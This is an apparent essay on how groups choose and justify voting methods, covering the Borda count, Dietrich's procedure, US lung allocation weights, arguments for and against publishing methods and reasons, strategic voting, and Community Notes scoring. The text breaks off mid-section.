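Barberà and Jackson try to explain which constitutions last, not which are better. A unanimity requirement preserves majority rule because any member can veto its replacement. That veto won't make majority rule seem fairer to a member who thinks it unfair. Their results also concern votes for or against a change, so they don't help a group choose between the Borda count and Condorcet's test.

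### Deciding a case without agreeing on a method

Dietrich's own proposal avoids a vote on methods. It rests on Procedural Autonomy, the premise that the group's own views about procedure should determine how its ballots become a decision, even if the group wants a monarchy. Each member submits a ballot and names the method they consider right, which may not be the one that helps their favourite option. The organisers apply each member's method to the ballots and choose the option that wins under the most members' methods.

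Suppose 30 people are electing one of four candidates. Fourteen think plurality is the right method, eight the Borda count and eight successive elimination. A plurality vote on methods would select plurality, which elects candidate 1. But the Borda count and successive elimination both elect candidate 2, who therefore wins under Dietrich's procedure by 16 to 14, even though the 16 disagree about which method is right.

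The procedure is less helpful when every method has a different winner. If the 55 voters from York College each named one of the five methods, it would amount to a plurality vote on methods. The procedure is also easy to manipulate, because anyone who can predict the ballots can name whichever method elects their favourite. Dietrich suggests collecting views about methods once, before any case arises, when members have little to gain by misreporting them.

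Dietrich proves that this procedure is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms, a result partly analogous to May's theorem on majority rule. One axiom gives everyone's view about procedure the same weight, which overrides the view of any member who thinks experts should have more say about procedure. Dietrich doesn't claim to have proved the premise, and acknowledges that members may be poor judges of procedure or unwilling to look beyond their own interests. The group would still need a reason to adopt Dietrich's procedure over another.

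*Voting by Axioms* (Schmidtlein and Endriss, 2023) proposes that a group rank sets of axioms from most to least desirable. Once the ballots are in, the group uses the first set for which every method that satisfies the axioms gives the same result on those ballots. For example, the group might put first the axiom that a Condorcet winner must win, and second a set of axioms that only the Borda count satisfies. On the York College ballots, e wins under the first axiom. If the majorities formed a cycle, that axiom would not apply, and the Borda winner would be elected under the second set. This is Black's rule, but the members also learn which principle decided the result.

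Ranking the sets is laborious because six axioms can form up to 63 of them. Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest ranking the individual axioms and using that ranking to order the sets, with smaller sets first. They think the approach best suits important decisions by small groups with few options.

Letting members choose the method doesn't end disagreement about values. Members who disagree about whether majority support matters more than broad acceptability will rank the axioms differently, and combining their rankings is another aggregation problem. Berker and colleagues' consistency test avoids this problem only because it doesn't involve asking members which method they think is right. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, show that voting by axioms can produce decisions that violate the axioms used to reach them. They also consider choosing whatever decision the most members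 would accept. If some members care which rule the group uses and others care only that the result suits the ballots, there may be no single rule that selects such a decision for every set of ballots.

### A vote among voting theorists

The specialists who met in Normandy in 2010 came close to carrying out the original proposal. Laslier reports that they nominated 18 methods for electing a town's mayor by writing them on a paper board. Twenty-two participants then cast approval ballots. These were some of the totals:

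| Method | Approvals out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Successive elimination | 10 |
| Copeland (most one-to-one contests won) | 9 |
| Kemeny | 8 |
| Two-round runoff | 6 |
| Borda count | 4 |
| Plurality | 0 |

William Zwicker, who proposed both the vote and the approval ballot, expected the group to split over using one of the candidate methods to judge the rest, but nobody objected. The experts disagreed about which method was best, yet they all accepted one for this vote and did not need another vote to choose it.

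They accepted the procedure without necessarily endorsing it. Nicolaus Tideman thought approval ballots were a reasonable way to learn how much support each method had, but he would have wanted more time and a ranking of the options before making a collective judgment. The procedure was also easy to accept because its result bound nobody.

William Gehrlein remarked that approval voting "is the clear winner when voting is done by Approval Voting". Laslier recounted the ballots in several other ways and got similar rankings, but every recount used the same approval ballots, which don't record how voters rank the methods they approve or those they reject. Dan Felsenthal later supplied a full ranking and put approval voting 16th of the 18, two places below plurality. Plurality's score of zero therefore doesn't mean that everyone considered it the worst method. Zwicker approved many methods partly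 to make plurality look bad.

The list was informal, and Fuad Aleskerov knew of more than 30 rules that could have been on it. Some participants were thinking of a large electorate and others of a city council. Only 22 people voted, all from one workshop, so the vote is better evidence that these specialists rejected plurality for this purpose than that approval voting is the best method or that most specialists think it is.

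### Where the regress can end

The regress can stop at the first vote, because members' consent can be a good reason to use a method without being the only possible reason. A rule that counts every member once has something in its favour before anyone votes on it, and a rule that counts only the chair's friends doesn't become fair because those friends vote for it. If a method had authority only when an earlier legitimate vote had selected it, no first vote could be legitimate and the regress would never end.

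One can stop at a method to which nobody objects, as in Normandy. Buchanan and Tullock likewise emphasised full consent. Unanimous consent works well if people understand what they are accepting and can object without penalty. When stakes are high, though, someone usually objects, and a unanimity rule then lets that person preserve the existing arrangement.

Most groups inherit a constitution with procedures for changing their rules, which ends the regress in practice but doesn't justify the result. In the club of 100, an inherited two-thirds rule would survive even though 60 members wanted to get rid of it. A rule's survival is better evidence of consent when the rule would also have won under other voting procedures. Britain's 67.9% vote for plurality would have been enough even if successive elimination had been in force and replacing it had required two-thirds of the vote. Switzerland's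 66.8% vote for proportional representation would also have narrowly met a two-thirds requirement. New Zealand's reform would not have met it, so the outcome there depended on the threshold as well as on what voters wanted. Even the British result shows only that voters preferred plurality to the one alternative on the ballot.

A group can also try to agree before anyone knows whom a method will favour. Barberà and Jackson's result offers some support for this idea, since members who are equally likely to want change all favour majority rule. They add that a rule chosen before people learn how likely they are to want change will last only if it is self-stable once they do. Such ignorance removes self-interest but leaves differences in values. The specialists in Normandy, for example, had no mayoral candidate to help, yet they still spread their approvals over 15 methods.

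## The case for publishing the method and its values

Most people who live under a method of collective choice had no part in choosing it, and some voted against it. They can still ask what the method is, which aims it serves and why their group uses it. Economists and political philosophers have given different arguments for answering these questions openly.

### Value judgments as stated premises

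The American economist Abram Bergson made an early version of this case in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938). Other economists had derived conditions for maximum welfare, and he set out to state exactly which value judgments their derivations needed. He wrote welfare as a function of everything that might affect it, such as what each household consumes and how much each person works, and left its form open.

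An economist who wants to draw conclusions about W then has to add value judgments one at a time. Suppose W rises whenever someone gets more of what they prefer and nobody gets less. The economist can then reject an arrangement in which two people would both gain from a swap, but needs a further judgment about their relative claims to decide how much each should start with. Economists at Cambridge had tried to settle such questions by adding up people's utilities. Bergson replied that however well we measure utility, we still need a value judgment to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

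The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal eventually came to a similar view. In a 1930 book, later translated as *The Political Element in the Development of Economic Theory*, he looked for political assumptions hidden in supposedly scientific doctrines, hoping that removing them would leave a value-free science. He later called this hope naive. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race relations in the United States, he stated his value premises instead. He judged the treatment of Black Americans by the ideals of liberty and equality that most Americans professed.

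Both men thought that the premises should be values that people in the society hold. If an expert follows their advice, critics can separately challenge whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the society accepts those premises.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

Bergson and Myrdal were setting standards for experts, whereas the political argument starts from the people a decision affects. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made publicity a condition on any principle of justice. People choosing principles must assume that everyone will know the principles and know that others accept them, so a principle that works only while people are unaware of it fails. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, so the condition does not automatically extend to a club electing its chair. It seems more fitting for decisions that people depend on and cannot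 avoid, such as who receives scarce medical treatment.

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an account of fair rationing for such decisions in the late 1990s. They began from disagreement. Reasonable people differ over how much priority to give the sickest patients, for example, or when small benefits to many should outweigh a large benefit to a few. If no principle can settle these questions to everyone's satisfaction, the process has to make the result acceptable. Daniels and Sabin called their standard accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

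- Publicity: the public can find out both the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

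An insurer that published all its rules but refused every appeal would meet the first condition and fail the third. The relevance condition also leaves much undecided, since fair-minded people can agree that urgency and expected benefit both matter but disagree about how to weight them.

Riker had concluded from theorems such as Arrow's that election results lack the meaning populists find in them. In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn conclude from Arrow's theorem instead that institutions have to explain their decisions. If one option were best by every standard, nobody would need an explanation, but when aims conflict, every decision sacrifices something, and the people who cared about it are entitled to know why. Patty and Penn prove that a suitable explanation always exists for at least one option, though not for every option. On the 55 ballots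 from York College, for instance, someone who appeals to majority comparisons can defend e but not a, which loses to every other option.

An institution could still decide first and choose a principle to justify the decision afterwards, like a chair who picks the voting rule after seeing the ballots. A reason constrains a decision only if the group commits to that reason before knowing whom it will favour.

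### From a published method to a proposed change

Publication is supposed to make a decision easier to check and challenge in four steps:

1. Someone who knows the method before the vote can predict which ballots would produce which results, and can object before anyone knows who will gain.
2. Someone who also has the ballots can recompute the result.
3. If the sums are right, a person who still objects can locate the disagreement in the inputs, the method or the values behind it.
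4. That person can then propose a specific change and try it on the same ballots.

People need to know the method in advance to predict a decision, and they need the inputs to recompute it. They can argue about the values behind it much more easily if the group has published its reasons. Any proposal they make also needs someone with the power to adopt it.

Suppose that the 55 voters are members of a society who have elected d as their chair by the Borda count. A full disclosure might read like this:

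| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Who counted | All 55 people who were members on the day of the vote. Guests and former members had no vote. |
| Ballot | Each member ranked all five candidates, without ties. We did not ask how strongly members felt. We returned incomplete ballots for correction. |
| Method | The Borda count: four points for a first place, then three, two, one and none. The highest total wins. |
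| Tie-break | We draw lots in front of the members. This year we did not need to. |
| Result | d 136, e 134, c 107, b 101, a 72. |
| Axioms kept | Exchanging two members' ballots changes nothing. The points treat all candidates alike. If everyone prefers x to y, x finishes above y. Extra support never harms a candidate. |
| Axioms broken | A candidate who beats every rival one to one can lose: e beat d by 28 to 27. A losing candidate can affect the result: without c, e would have beaten d by 98 points to 93. |
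| Reasons | The chair has to work with everyone, so we prefer broad acceptability to a narrow majority. |

A supporter of e who recomputes the totals will find them correct. The society has also conceded that e would have won a one-to-one contest, so the supporter can dispute only whether a majority of one should outweigh two Borda points, and could propose Black's rule for next year. A guest who wanted a vote objects to who was allowed to take part, which a recount would not change. A member who loved c and barely distinguished between the other options can object that the ballot did not record how strongly members preferred one option to another.

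The published method should include even the tie-break rule. If one of the 18 members who ranked the candidates a, d, e, c, b had swapped d and e, those two would have tied at 135 points, and the society would have drawn lots for its chair.

The society should publish the rules and the reasons for them before the vote. Afterwards it should add the result and its effects, perhaps with a sensitivity analysis. The line on which axioms the method breaks is the easiest to abuse. Theorists have proposed dozens of axioms, and officers who wanted to make the Borda count look good could list the ones it satisfies and leave out Condorcet's, which it breaks. Members should therefore be able to add to the list. They might also want to check that the published ballots match those cast, which can be difficult when the ballots are secret.

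### A published rule for choosing arguments

Some methods influence a vote before anyone casts a ballot. In a large online consultation, people may submit thousands of arguments, and software has to choose which few each voter sees. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that in a binding civic process this software should follow a published rule that meets seven criteria:

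- Determinism: the same evidence and settings always produce the same list.
- Evidence locality: an argument's score depends only on that argument and a small, specified set of others.
- Author blindness: it makes no difference who wrote an argument.
- Semantic abstinence: the software does not read the arguments when it chooses among them.
- Reproducibility: an auditor can reconstruct any past list from stored records.
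- Contestability: every score divides into parts that people can trace to public records.
- Configurability: each voter controls the settings for their own list.

Their rule gives an argument one point for each voter who endorsed it, plus a share of the endorsements of any arguments it rebuts or reinforces. In their example, a city asks its residents whether to extend the night buses. Twelve residents endorsed the argument that the extension would use existing vehicles and so cost little. This argument rebuts another one, about the subsidy, that has 39 endorsements. If the share for rebuttals is half, its score is 12 + 19.5 = 31.5. A resident who thinks the score is too high can dispute the number of endorsements, the claim that one argument rebuts the other, or the decision to set the share at half.

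A ranking system that learns from data usually allows no such breakdown. Syed and colleagues hold that such opaque systems should not be allowed in a binding civic process, however well they rank. They compare this with the secret ballot, which we don't defend as a more accurate measure of preferences than open voting. They present their position as a normative claim and accept that no experiment could confirm or refute it.

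The comparison is a good reason to think that a procedural requirement can take priority over performance, but it doesn't establish that all seven criteria should. Semantic abstinence, for instance, isn't needed to recompute a list. Syed and colleagues describe another selection rule, which reads topic labels attached to the arguments and which they assess as deterministic and reproducible. They exclude it partly because they don't want software to judge what an argument is about. That preference is a value judgment separate from the case for publication.

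The paper reports about 17,000 simulations in which software agents read lists, voted and wrote arguments. Its estimate of how much the criteria reduce coverage comes from only ten of these runs, with 1,000 agents and lists of up to 20 arguments per side. On average, the lists contained 80.6% of the reasons that had appeared on each side by the end. A selector that could read the labels would have reached 83.7%. The difference is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the paper's abstract gives it as 0.035. In all ten runs, the label-reading selector covered every reason available when it made each list, so no other selector could have covered more. Most of the remaining shortfall arose because early voters arrived before other agents had written their arguments.

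The small loss in coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because choosing arguments at random did almost as well. In a larger set of runs where every argument was competent, the rule covered 82.1% of the reasons and random lists covered 81.8%. The rule had a clearer advantage when 70% of newly written arguments failed to justify their position. In one version of that test, it covered 58% and random lists covered 51%. But when a quarter of the agents flooded the debate with arguments that repeated the same few reasons, random lists covered 44% and the rule only 37%. In all these conditions, the rule was much better than random lists at showing voters the arguments that others had endorsed.

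Syed and colleagues did not test a learned ranking system or human voters. Their results suggest that a published rule need not reduce coverage much, but give no evidence that people would use the breakdown of a score to challenge it. Choosing the settings is also still a value judgment. With many poor arguments in circulation, counting rebuttals and reinforcements raised coverage from 51% to 58%, but the lists captured 72% of the endorsements they could have, down from 76%. Syed and colleagues leave this choice to each voter.

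### How the United States ranks patients for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for offering donated organs in the United States. In March 2023, lungs became the first organ it allocates by a single composite score, which OPTN (2021) presented as a replacement for rigid boundaries between groups of patients. For each donor, every compatible candidate receives a score out of 100, and the highest score gets the first offer. The network publishes the weights, which it has changed once:

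| Component | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Difficulty of finding a match: blood type, antibodies and height, weighted equally | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 when joining the waiting list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ in the past | 5 | 4.72 |
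| Short distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's | 10 | 15 |

To set the original weights, the network first inferred people's priorities from their choices, and its lung committee then asked for further analysis. In OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021), the network invited public comment on the weights. According to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), simulations compared versions in which distance had a weight of 10, 15 or 20, and in which urgency counted either the same as survival after a transplant or twice as much. The version that became policy gave distance a weight of 10 and counted urgency and survival equally. Simulations can estimate how many patients would receive transplants under each version, but they can't determine how much urgency should count against long-term survival.

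Blood type soon caused trouble. Type O candidates can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors, while type AB candidates can receive lungs from anyone. Blood type had a weight of five, but a steep curve converted the proportion of incompatible donors, x, into points:

points = 5 × (100ˣ − 1)/99

For type O, x is about 0.5, which gives 0.455 points. No other blood type is harder to match, so blood type could never add half a point, although its published weight was five.

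The committee had considered giving type O candidates more priority, but the simulations predicted that these candidates would receive more transplants anyway. Instead, they received 276 in the first three months, down from 308 in the previous three, while candidates of every other blood type received more than before. Type O candidates' share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, although they made up about half of the waiting list. The modellers later found that their simulation had let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the predicted increase had included transplants that would never take place.

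The committee proposed a shallower curve that gives type O candidates the full five points, type B 2.24 and type A 0.30. After a two-week public comment period, the new points took effect on 27 September 2023, 11 weeks after the committee received the three-month figures. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that the number of type O transplants then rose. Type O candidates got 11 times as many points after the correction, but the weight for blood type stayed at five, so anyone who read only the weights would have missed both the fault and its correction.

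Publication seems to have done little to expose this fault. According to the network's account, it came to light through the network's own monitoring, complaints from transplant programmes about a growing queue of type O patients, and the modellers' checks of their work. An attentive outsider could have noticed how few points type O candidates received, but would have needed a reason to doubt the simulation. Having an explicit rule helped more with diagnosis and repair. Staff could establish that the real allocation software screened for blood type correctly and only the simulation did not. The committee could then propose new points and estimate their effect by reordering past lists of candidates.

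*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, found early evidence of more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the score. The previous rules were also public, although the relative importance of each factor was harder to see, so these gains are better evidence for the new priorities than for publishing them.

### A second revision, by emergency action

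Publishing a ranking does not ensure that anyone follows it. In October 2025, the federal agency that oversees the network documented a rise in allocation out of sequence, in which the network's members give organs to patients outside the official order. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* found that the median distance rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles in the first three months of the new score. The network's board reasoned that members would comply more often if lungs had less far to travel. On 20 November 2025, the board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight for distance from 10 to 15 and reduce all the others in proportion, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

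Along with this seemingly modest change, the board replaced the formulas that turn distance into points. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less for distance than a candidate 400 miles away. Under the new formulas, the difference is nine points. Suppose lungs from a type O donor could go to a type O candidate 1,000 miles away or to a type AB candidate 400 miles away, and the candidates are otherwise identical. Before the changes, the type O candidate would have led by about 3.7 points, but now the type AB candidate leads by about 4.3. Anyone can make this calculation from the published formulas, without access to medical records.

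The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to the network in February with the support of 17 other patient groups. It pointed out that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, cited modelling that suggested more deaths among candidates who are hard to match, and asked when the public could comment. The new weights took effect in May, and the foundation gave 3 July as the deadline for comments. The change expires after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

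Readers can use published weights to correct critics as well as officials. On the comment page for OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, one critic objected that the board had taken five points from patients with biological disadvantages. Those patients' category actually lost 0.83 of a point, because the board spread the reduction across the whole score. The same critic complained that nobody had consulted the public beforehand, a complaint that publishing the weights does not address.

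The network did well on publicity by Daniels and Sabin's standard. The board's reason was also relevant, since a fair ranking does little for patients if hospitals bypass it, but the patient groups disputed that bypassing was still a serious problem for lungs. The network did worse on the other two conditions. People could comment only once the change was under way, and the rise in allocation out of sequence suggests that enforcement had been weak.

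### Publication without recourse

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, argues more generally that publication is not enough. She imagines a social scientist who builds a measure of national wellbeing on her own moral views. Ministers then choose whatever policies raise it and tell the public that they are following the science. The scientist's values now shape policy, though nobody elected her. If the scientist published her reasoning, citizens could see which values she had used, but Thoma points out that they might still have no recourse if they rejected those values.

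This objection is a reason not to rely on publication alone. A right to see the method should come with a way to contest it, as Daniels and Sabin also require. But the objection doesn't justify keeping the values hidden, since citizens who don't know the values have even less chance of changing them.

Thoma's second objection applies even if the public has chosen the values democratically. The United Kingdom's Consumer Prices Index weights each household by its share of total spending, so richer households count for more. The Office for National Statistics publishes a great deal about its methods, and anti-poverty campaigners could identify what they disliked. But they had no comparable official figures for the cheap goods that the poorest households buy, so they had to rely on anecdotes against opponents who could cite national statistics. A majority vote for the existing index would not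 have removed this disadvantage.

Thoma's remedy is to publish more measures. New Zealand reports 12 dimensions of wellbeing without combining them into one number, and the OECD's Better Life Index lets users set their own weights for 11 dimensions. In 2022 the UK statistics office announced a set of indices that count every household equally and another that tracks the cheapest versions of common items. One risk is that people will pick whichever figure suits them, as when a business uses a low inflation index to set wages and a high one to set prices. Thoma thinks others could easily detect this if everyone had equal access to the figures. That may be optimistic because, as she acknowledges, some people have more time and skill to use them than others.

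A lung can go to only one patient, so the network cannot let everyone choose their own weights when it makes an offer. It can still publish many measures of how the score performs. Its monitoring plan for the latest change covers transplants and deaths by blood type, height, diagnosis, age group and region. In 2023, monitoring revealed the decline in type O transplants because the committee had decided in advance to count transplants by blood type. Patients who share a disadvantage not on the list would have to collect the evidence themselves.

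## The case for leaving the method unstated

Anyone can look up how many points the lung score gives a patient for being under 18 and how many for being close to death. Some writers think this kind of openness does harm that its supporters overlook. It may damage values that a society wants to keep, break up agreements, distort expert judgment or help people cheat.

These arguments favour different kinds of secrecy, since a group can keep its method, its ballots or its reasons private without hiding the other two. A national election usually has a published rule and secret ballots, and voters don't have to explain their choices. A jury deliberates in private and gives no reasons for its verdict, but the number of votes required to convict is public.

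### Ranking lives in public

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt examined how societies ration lifesaving goods, such as dialysis machines. A society that calls life priceless but buys too few machines lets some patients die, and any open rule for choosing who gets treated contradicts its stated values. If it ranks patients by their usefulness, it declares some lives worth less than others. If it sells places, it puts a price on survival, and if it draws lots, it ignores differences that many people think matter. Bioethics Today's *Death Panels* summarizes the book as arguing that societies can make these choices only by hiding them from public scrutiny. Calabresi and Bobbitt recognized that concealment sacrifices honesty. They discussed, as one method, a jury-like body that decides case by case without giving reasons, so that no general ranking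 of lives appears.

This argument rests partly on a psychological claim that people find such trade-offs intolerable when they see them. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested this claim in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They call a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money. A tragic trade-off weighs one sacred value against another, such as one person's life against another's.

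The 127 students in the first experiment came from campus political groups ranging from libertarians to Marxists. They judged five routine purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine controversial ones, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the controversial ones. The libertarians felt little outrage at either, so what counts as taboo depends on the community.

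In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or use the money for equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two equally sick boys. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it hard and thought about it for a long time. These were the average levels of outrage:

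| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves either boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Even when Robert saved Johnny, he provoked more than twice as much outrage if he had thought hard about the money first. An official who has to weigh lives against budgets therefore has a motive to hide the weighing. But when Robert had to choose between two boys, participants thought better of him for agonising over it. The lung score compares patients only with one another, so these results give the transplant network little reason to hide its deliberations. A health agency that refuses a drug because of its price has more reason to hide them.

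Outrage can also leave a value intact. Tetlock and colleagues asked participants whether they would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Those who had read the taboo version were more willing than those who had read the tragic one (4.88 against 4.06 on the same scale). They seem to have responded to a threat to the value of life by reaffirming that value, which is the opposite of what Calabresi and Bobbitt feared. But Calabresi and Bobbitt were worried about years of open rationing, and a questionnaire about one fictional hospital cannot show what repeated exposure would do.

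How an official describes a trade-off also matters. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone reframes it as routine or tragic. Robert could point out that new equipment and better doctors would save other patients. If this is true, it tells people more than the original description did, and it may make secrecy unnecessary. But an administrator could use the same technique to disguise an ordinary budget cut.

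Secrecy about who gets a scarce treatment can also keep people from asking why it is scarce. In the early 1960s, an anonymous committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis. In 1962, *Life* magazine reported that the committee considered factors such as patients' income, education and occupation. Critics were appalled, and ten years later Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. The article was only one of many influences, and a larger budget cannot create more donor lungs. But if the public had never heard of the committee, it would have had no reason to object to the shortage of dialysis.

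### Agreement without shared principles

A demand for reasons can cause trouble even when nobody's life is at stake. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this helps keep society stable and lets people with different convictions show one another respect. Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea to democratic discussion. They open with John Stuart Mill's observation that people who differ about the ultimate standard of morality often agree about secondary aims.

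People can often agree on a method of collective choice while disagreeing about its purpose. If one committee member thinks that voting is a search for the truth and another that it is a search for compromise, they can still adopt the Kemeny method without settling the question. If the constitution requires them to state what voting is for, they may take much longer to agree, and they may end up with a method that both like less.

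Choosing the method first can change the result. If a chair made Dietrich's 30 voters first pick a method by plurality, candidate 1 would get the post, even though 16 of them prefer methods that would all elect candidate 2.

This argument supports giving modest reasons for a method, not hiding the method itself. The people in Sunstein's account know what they have agreed to do and share an explanation for it, though not a deep one. A society that elects its chair by the Borda count could publish the rule and every ballot, and explain only that its members want a chair most of them can work with. It need not say whether that matters because it makes people happier or because it treats them as equals.

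Modest reasons have drawbacks too. When a new kind of case arises, members who never agreed on a principle have less to guide them, and a member who disagrees may find nothing definite to object to. An apparent agreement can also be mere habit, as the use of the mean in health economics seems to be. Sunstein's argument applies when people know that their principles differ and decide to live with the difference, not when most of them have never noticed that there was a choice.

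### Reasons that outsiders can follow

Experts may be unable to explain their best reasons even when they want to. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people who know that everything they write will become public tend to write evasively. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks that the damage goes deeper, because the pressure to explain can change what experts do as well as what they say. The argument has four steps:

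1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the experts' actual reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts do and how they communicate.

Nguyen's argument depends mostly on the second step. Some expert reasons, such as a statistician's objection to an analysis, are explicit but take years of training to assess. Others are hard to put into words. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it is ill. If she may act only on reasons she can write down for a layperson, she has to work more like a beginner.

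The distortion depends on how closely outsiders can check. Under loose supervision, experts can act as they think best and invent a presentable reason afterwards. Under closer supervision, they have to avoid actions that lack a presentable reason. In the worst case, they come to care about the public measure itself. Nguyen cites research on American law schools by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. When a magazine began ranking the schools, administrators weighed their rank against other aims, but within a decade most seemed to have made it their main goal.

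One of Nguyen's cases is about how to combine competing considerations. According to the historian Theodore Porter, the US Army Corps of Engineers worked for more than a century without cost-benefit analysis, choosing projects by weighing many different values in words. Members of Congress kept accusing it of favouring particular places, and it could not dispel the suspicion with qualitative judgments. The Corps therefore began to publish sums of financial costs and benefits, which outsiders could audit but which tended to leave out whatever had no price. It had replaced an unstated method with a stated one, at least partly because the stated one was easy to defend.

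Similar pressure could lead a prize committee to replace careful discussion with a points table. But publishing a method does not always require experts to explain themselves. The telescope reviewers in Berker and colleagues' data gave each proposal a score, and the observatory could announce that it takes the mean without asking anyone to justify a score. Reviewers could still use judgment that they cannot put into words. Nguyen's argument is a good one for keeping each reviewer's reasons private, but not for hiding how the scores are combined.

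Nguyen also concedes that the argument applies least when experts are supposed to help people achieve their own values. Doctors know more than patients about what a treatment will do, but not about how much a patient should mind a particular side effect. The developers of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had to choose between conceptions of fairness, and Nguyen sees little reason to think that experts in machine learning are experts on fairness. Similarly, expertise in social choice theory helps someone designing a voting rule work out what the Borda count does, but gives them no special authority over whether a group should prefer a widely acceptable winner to a majority's favourite.

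Some intermediate arrangements put less pressure on experts. For example, one philosophy department can read essays by another's students and judge them by standards that both understand. This would reveal that a department's work had deteriorated, but it wouldn't satisfy a legislator who suspects the whole discipline. The right audience for a disclosure depends on its purpose, as the philosopher Kevin Elliott notes in a classification that *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* discusses. Elliott lists false trust among the dangers, along with unwarranted scepticism, so a disclosure can fail by reassuring people too much.

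### Exploiting a known method

Voters who know how a method works can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that almost no method prevents this. The theorem applies to methods that always pick a single winner from ranked ballots, leave nothing to chance, accept every possible ranking and allow at least three options to win. Under any such method, either one voter is a dictator, who always gets the option they rank highest among those that can win, or there is some combination of voters' preferences for which one voter can get a better result by misreporting theirs.

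For example, in the 55 ballots from York College, d wins under the Borda count with 136 points and e comes second with 134. Twelve voters have the ranking b, e, d, c, a, so they prefer e to d. If two of them instead report b, e, c, a, d, then d's total drops by four points to 132 and e wins.

Other voters can do the same. Eighteen voters whose true ranking is a, d, e, c, b want to protect d. Suppose all 18 move e to the bottom and report a, d, c, b, e, while all 12 voters in the first group move d to the bottom. Then c wins with 137 points, while d has 112 and e has 98. Each group was trying to help a candidate it liked, but together they elected c, which both honestly rank fourth out of five.

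To plan this, voters need to know the rule and have a fair idea of how everyone else will vote, since burying d achieves nothing unless d and e are close. A group can therefore publish its rule and still make gaming harder by keeping ballots secret until the count. Holliday and Pacuit's alternative, keeping voters unsure of the rule, leaves the weakness in whichever rule the chair applies, and colleagues who know the chair's habits can still exploit it. The theorem shows only that an opportunity for gaming exists on some profile. A group needs evidence about its own elections to judge whether gaming is common enough to justify hiding the rule.

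Keeping the formula secret protects even less against people who interfere with its inputs. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Seth Baum, 2024) classifies such interference by whether it targets standing, measurement or aggregation, and takes many of its examples from ordinary politics. Officials can affect standing through rules on voter identification or on whether people with criminal convictions may vote. Others can tell opponents the wrong election date, refuse employees time off to vote, or use violence, as the Ku Klux Klan did against Black Americans. A pollster can bias measurement by asking loaded questions, and a government can try to change what people value through propaganda or forced assimilation.

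None of these tactics requires much knowledge of the voting rule, because under almost any rule a candidate does better when voters who oppose them stay at home. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include ethics teaching and the campaign for women's suffrage, so not all of it is bad. Someone has to decide which kinds to resist. Baum argues that they cannot derive the standard for this decision from society's combined values, because the standard affects what those values turn out to be.

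### Community Notes, a method open to attackers and critics

Community Notes, a programme on the social media platform X, is a large public test of whether an open method can withstand gaming. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, with pseudonyms in place of the raters' names, so anyone who wants to promote or suppress a note can study how the system works.

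A simple count of helpful ratings would let the larger or more active political side win every dispute. X's software instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In outline, it fits this equation to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

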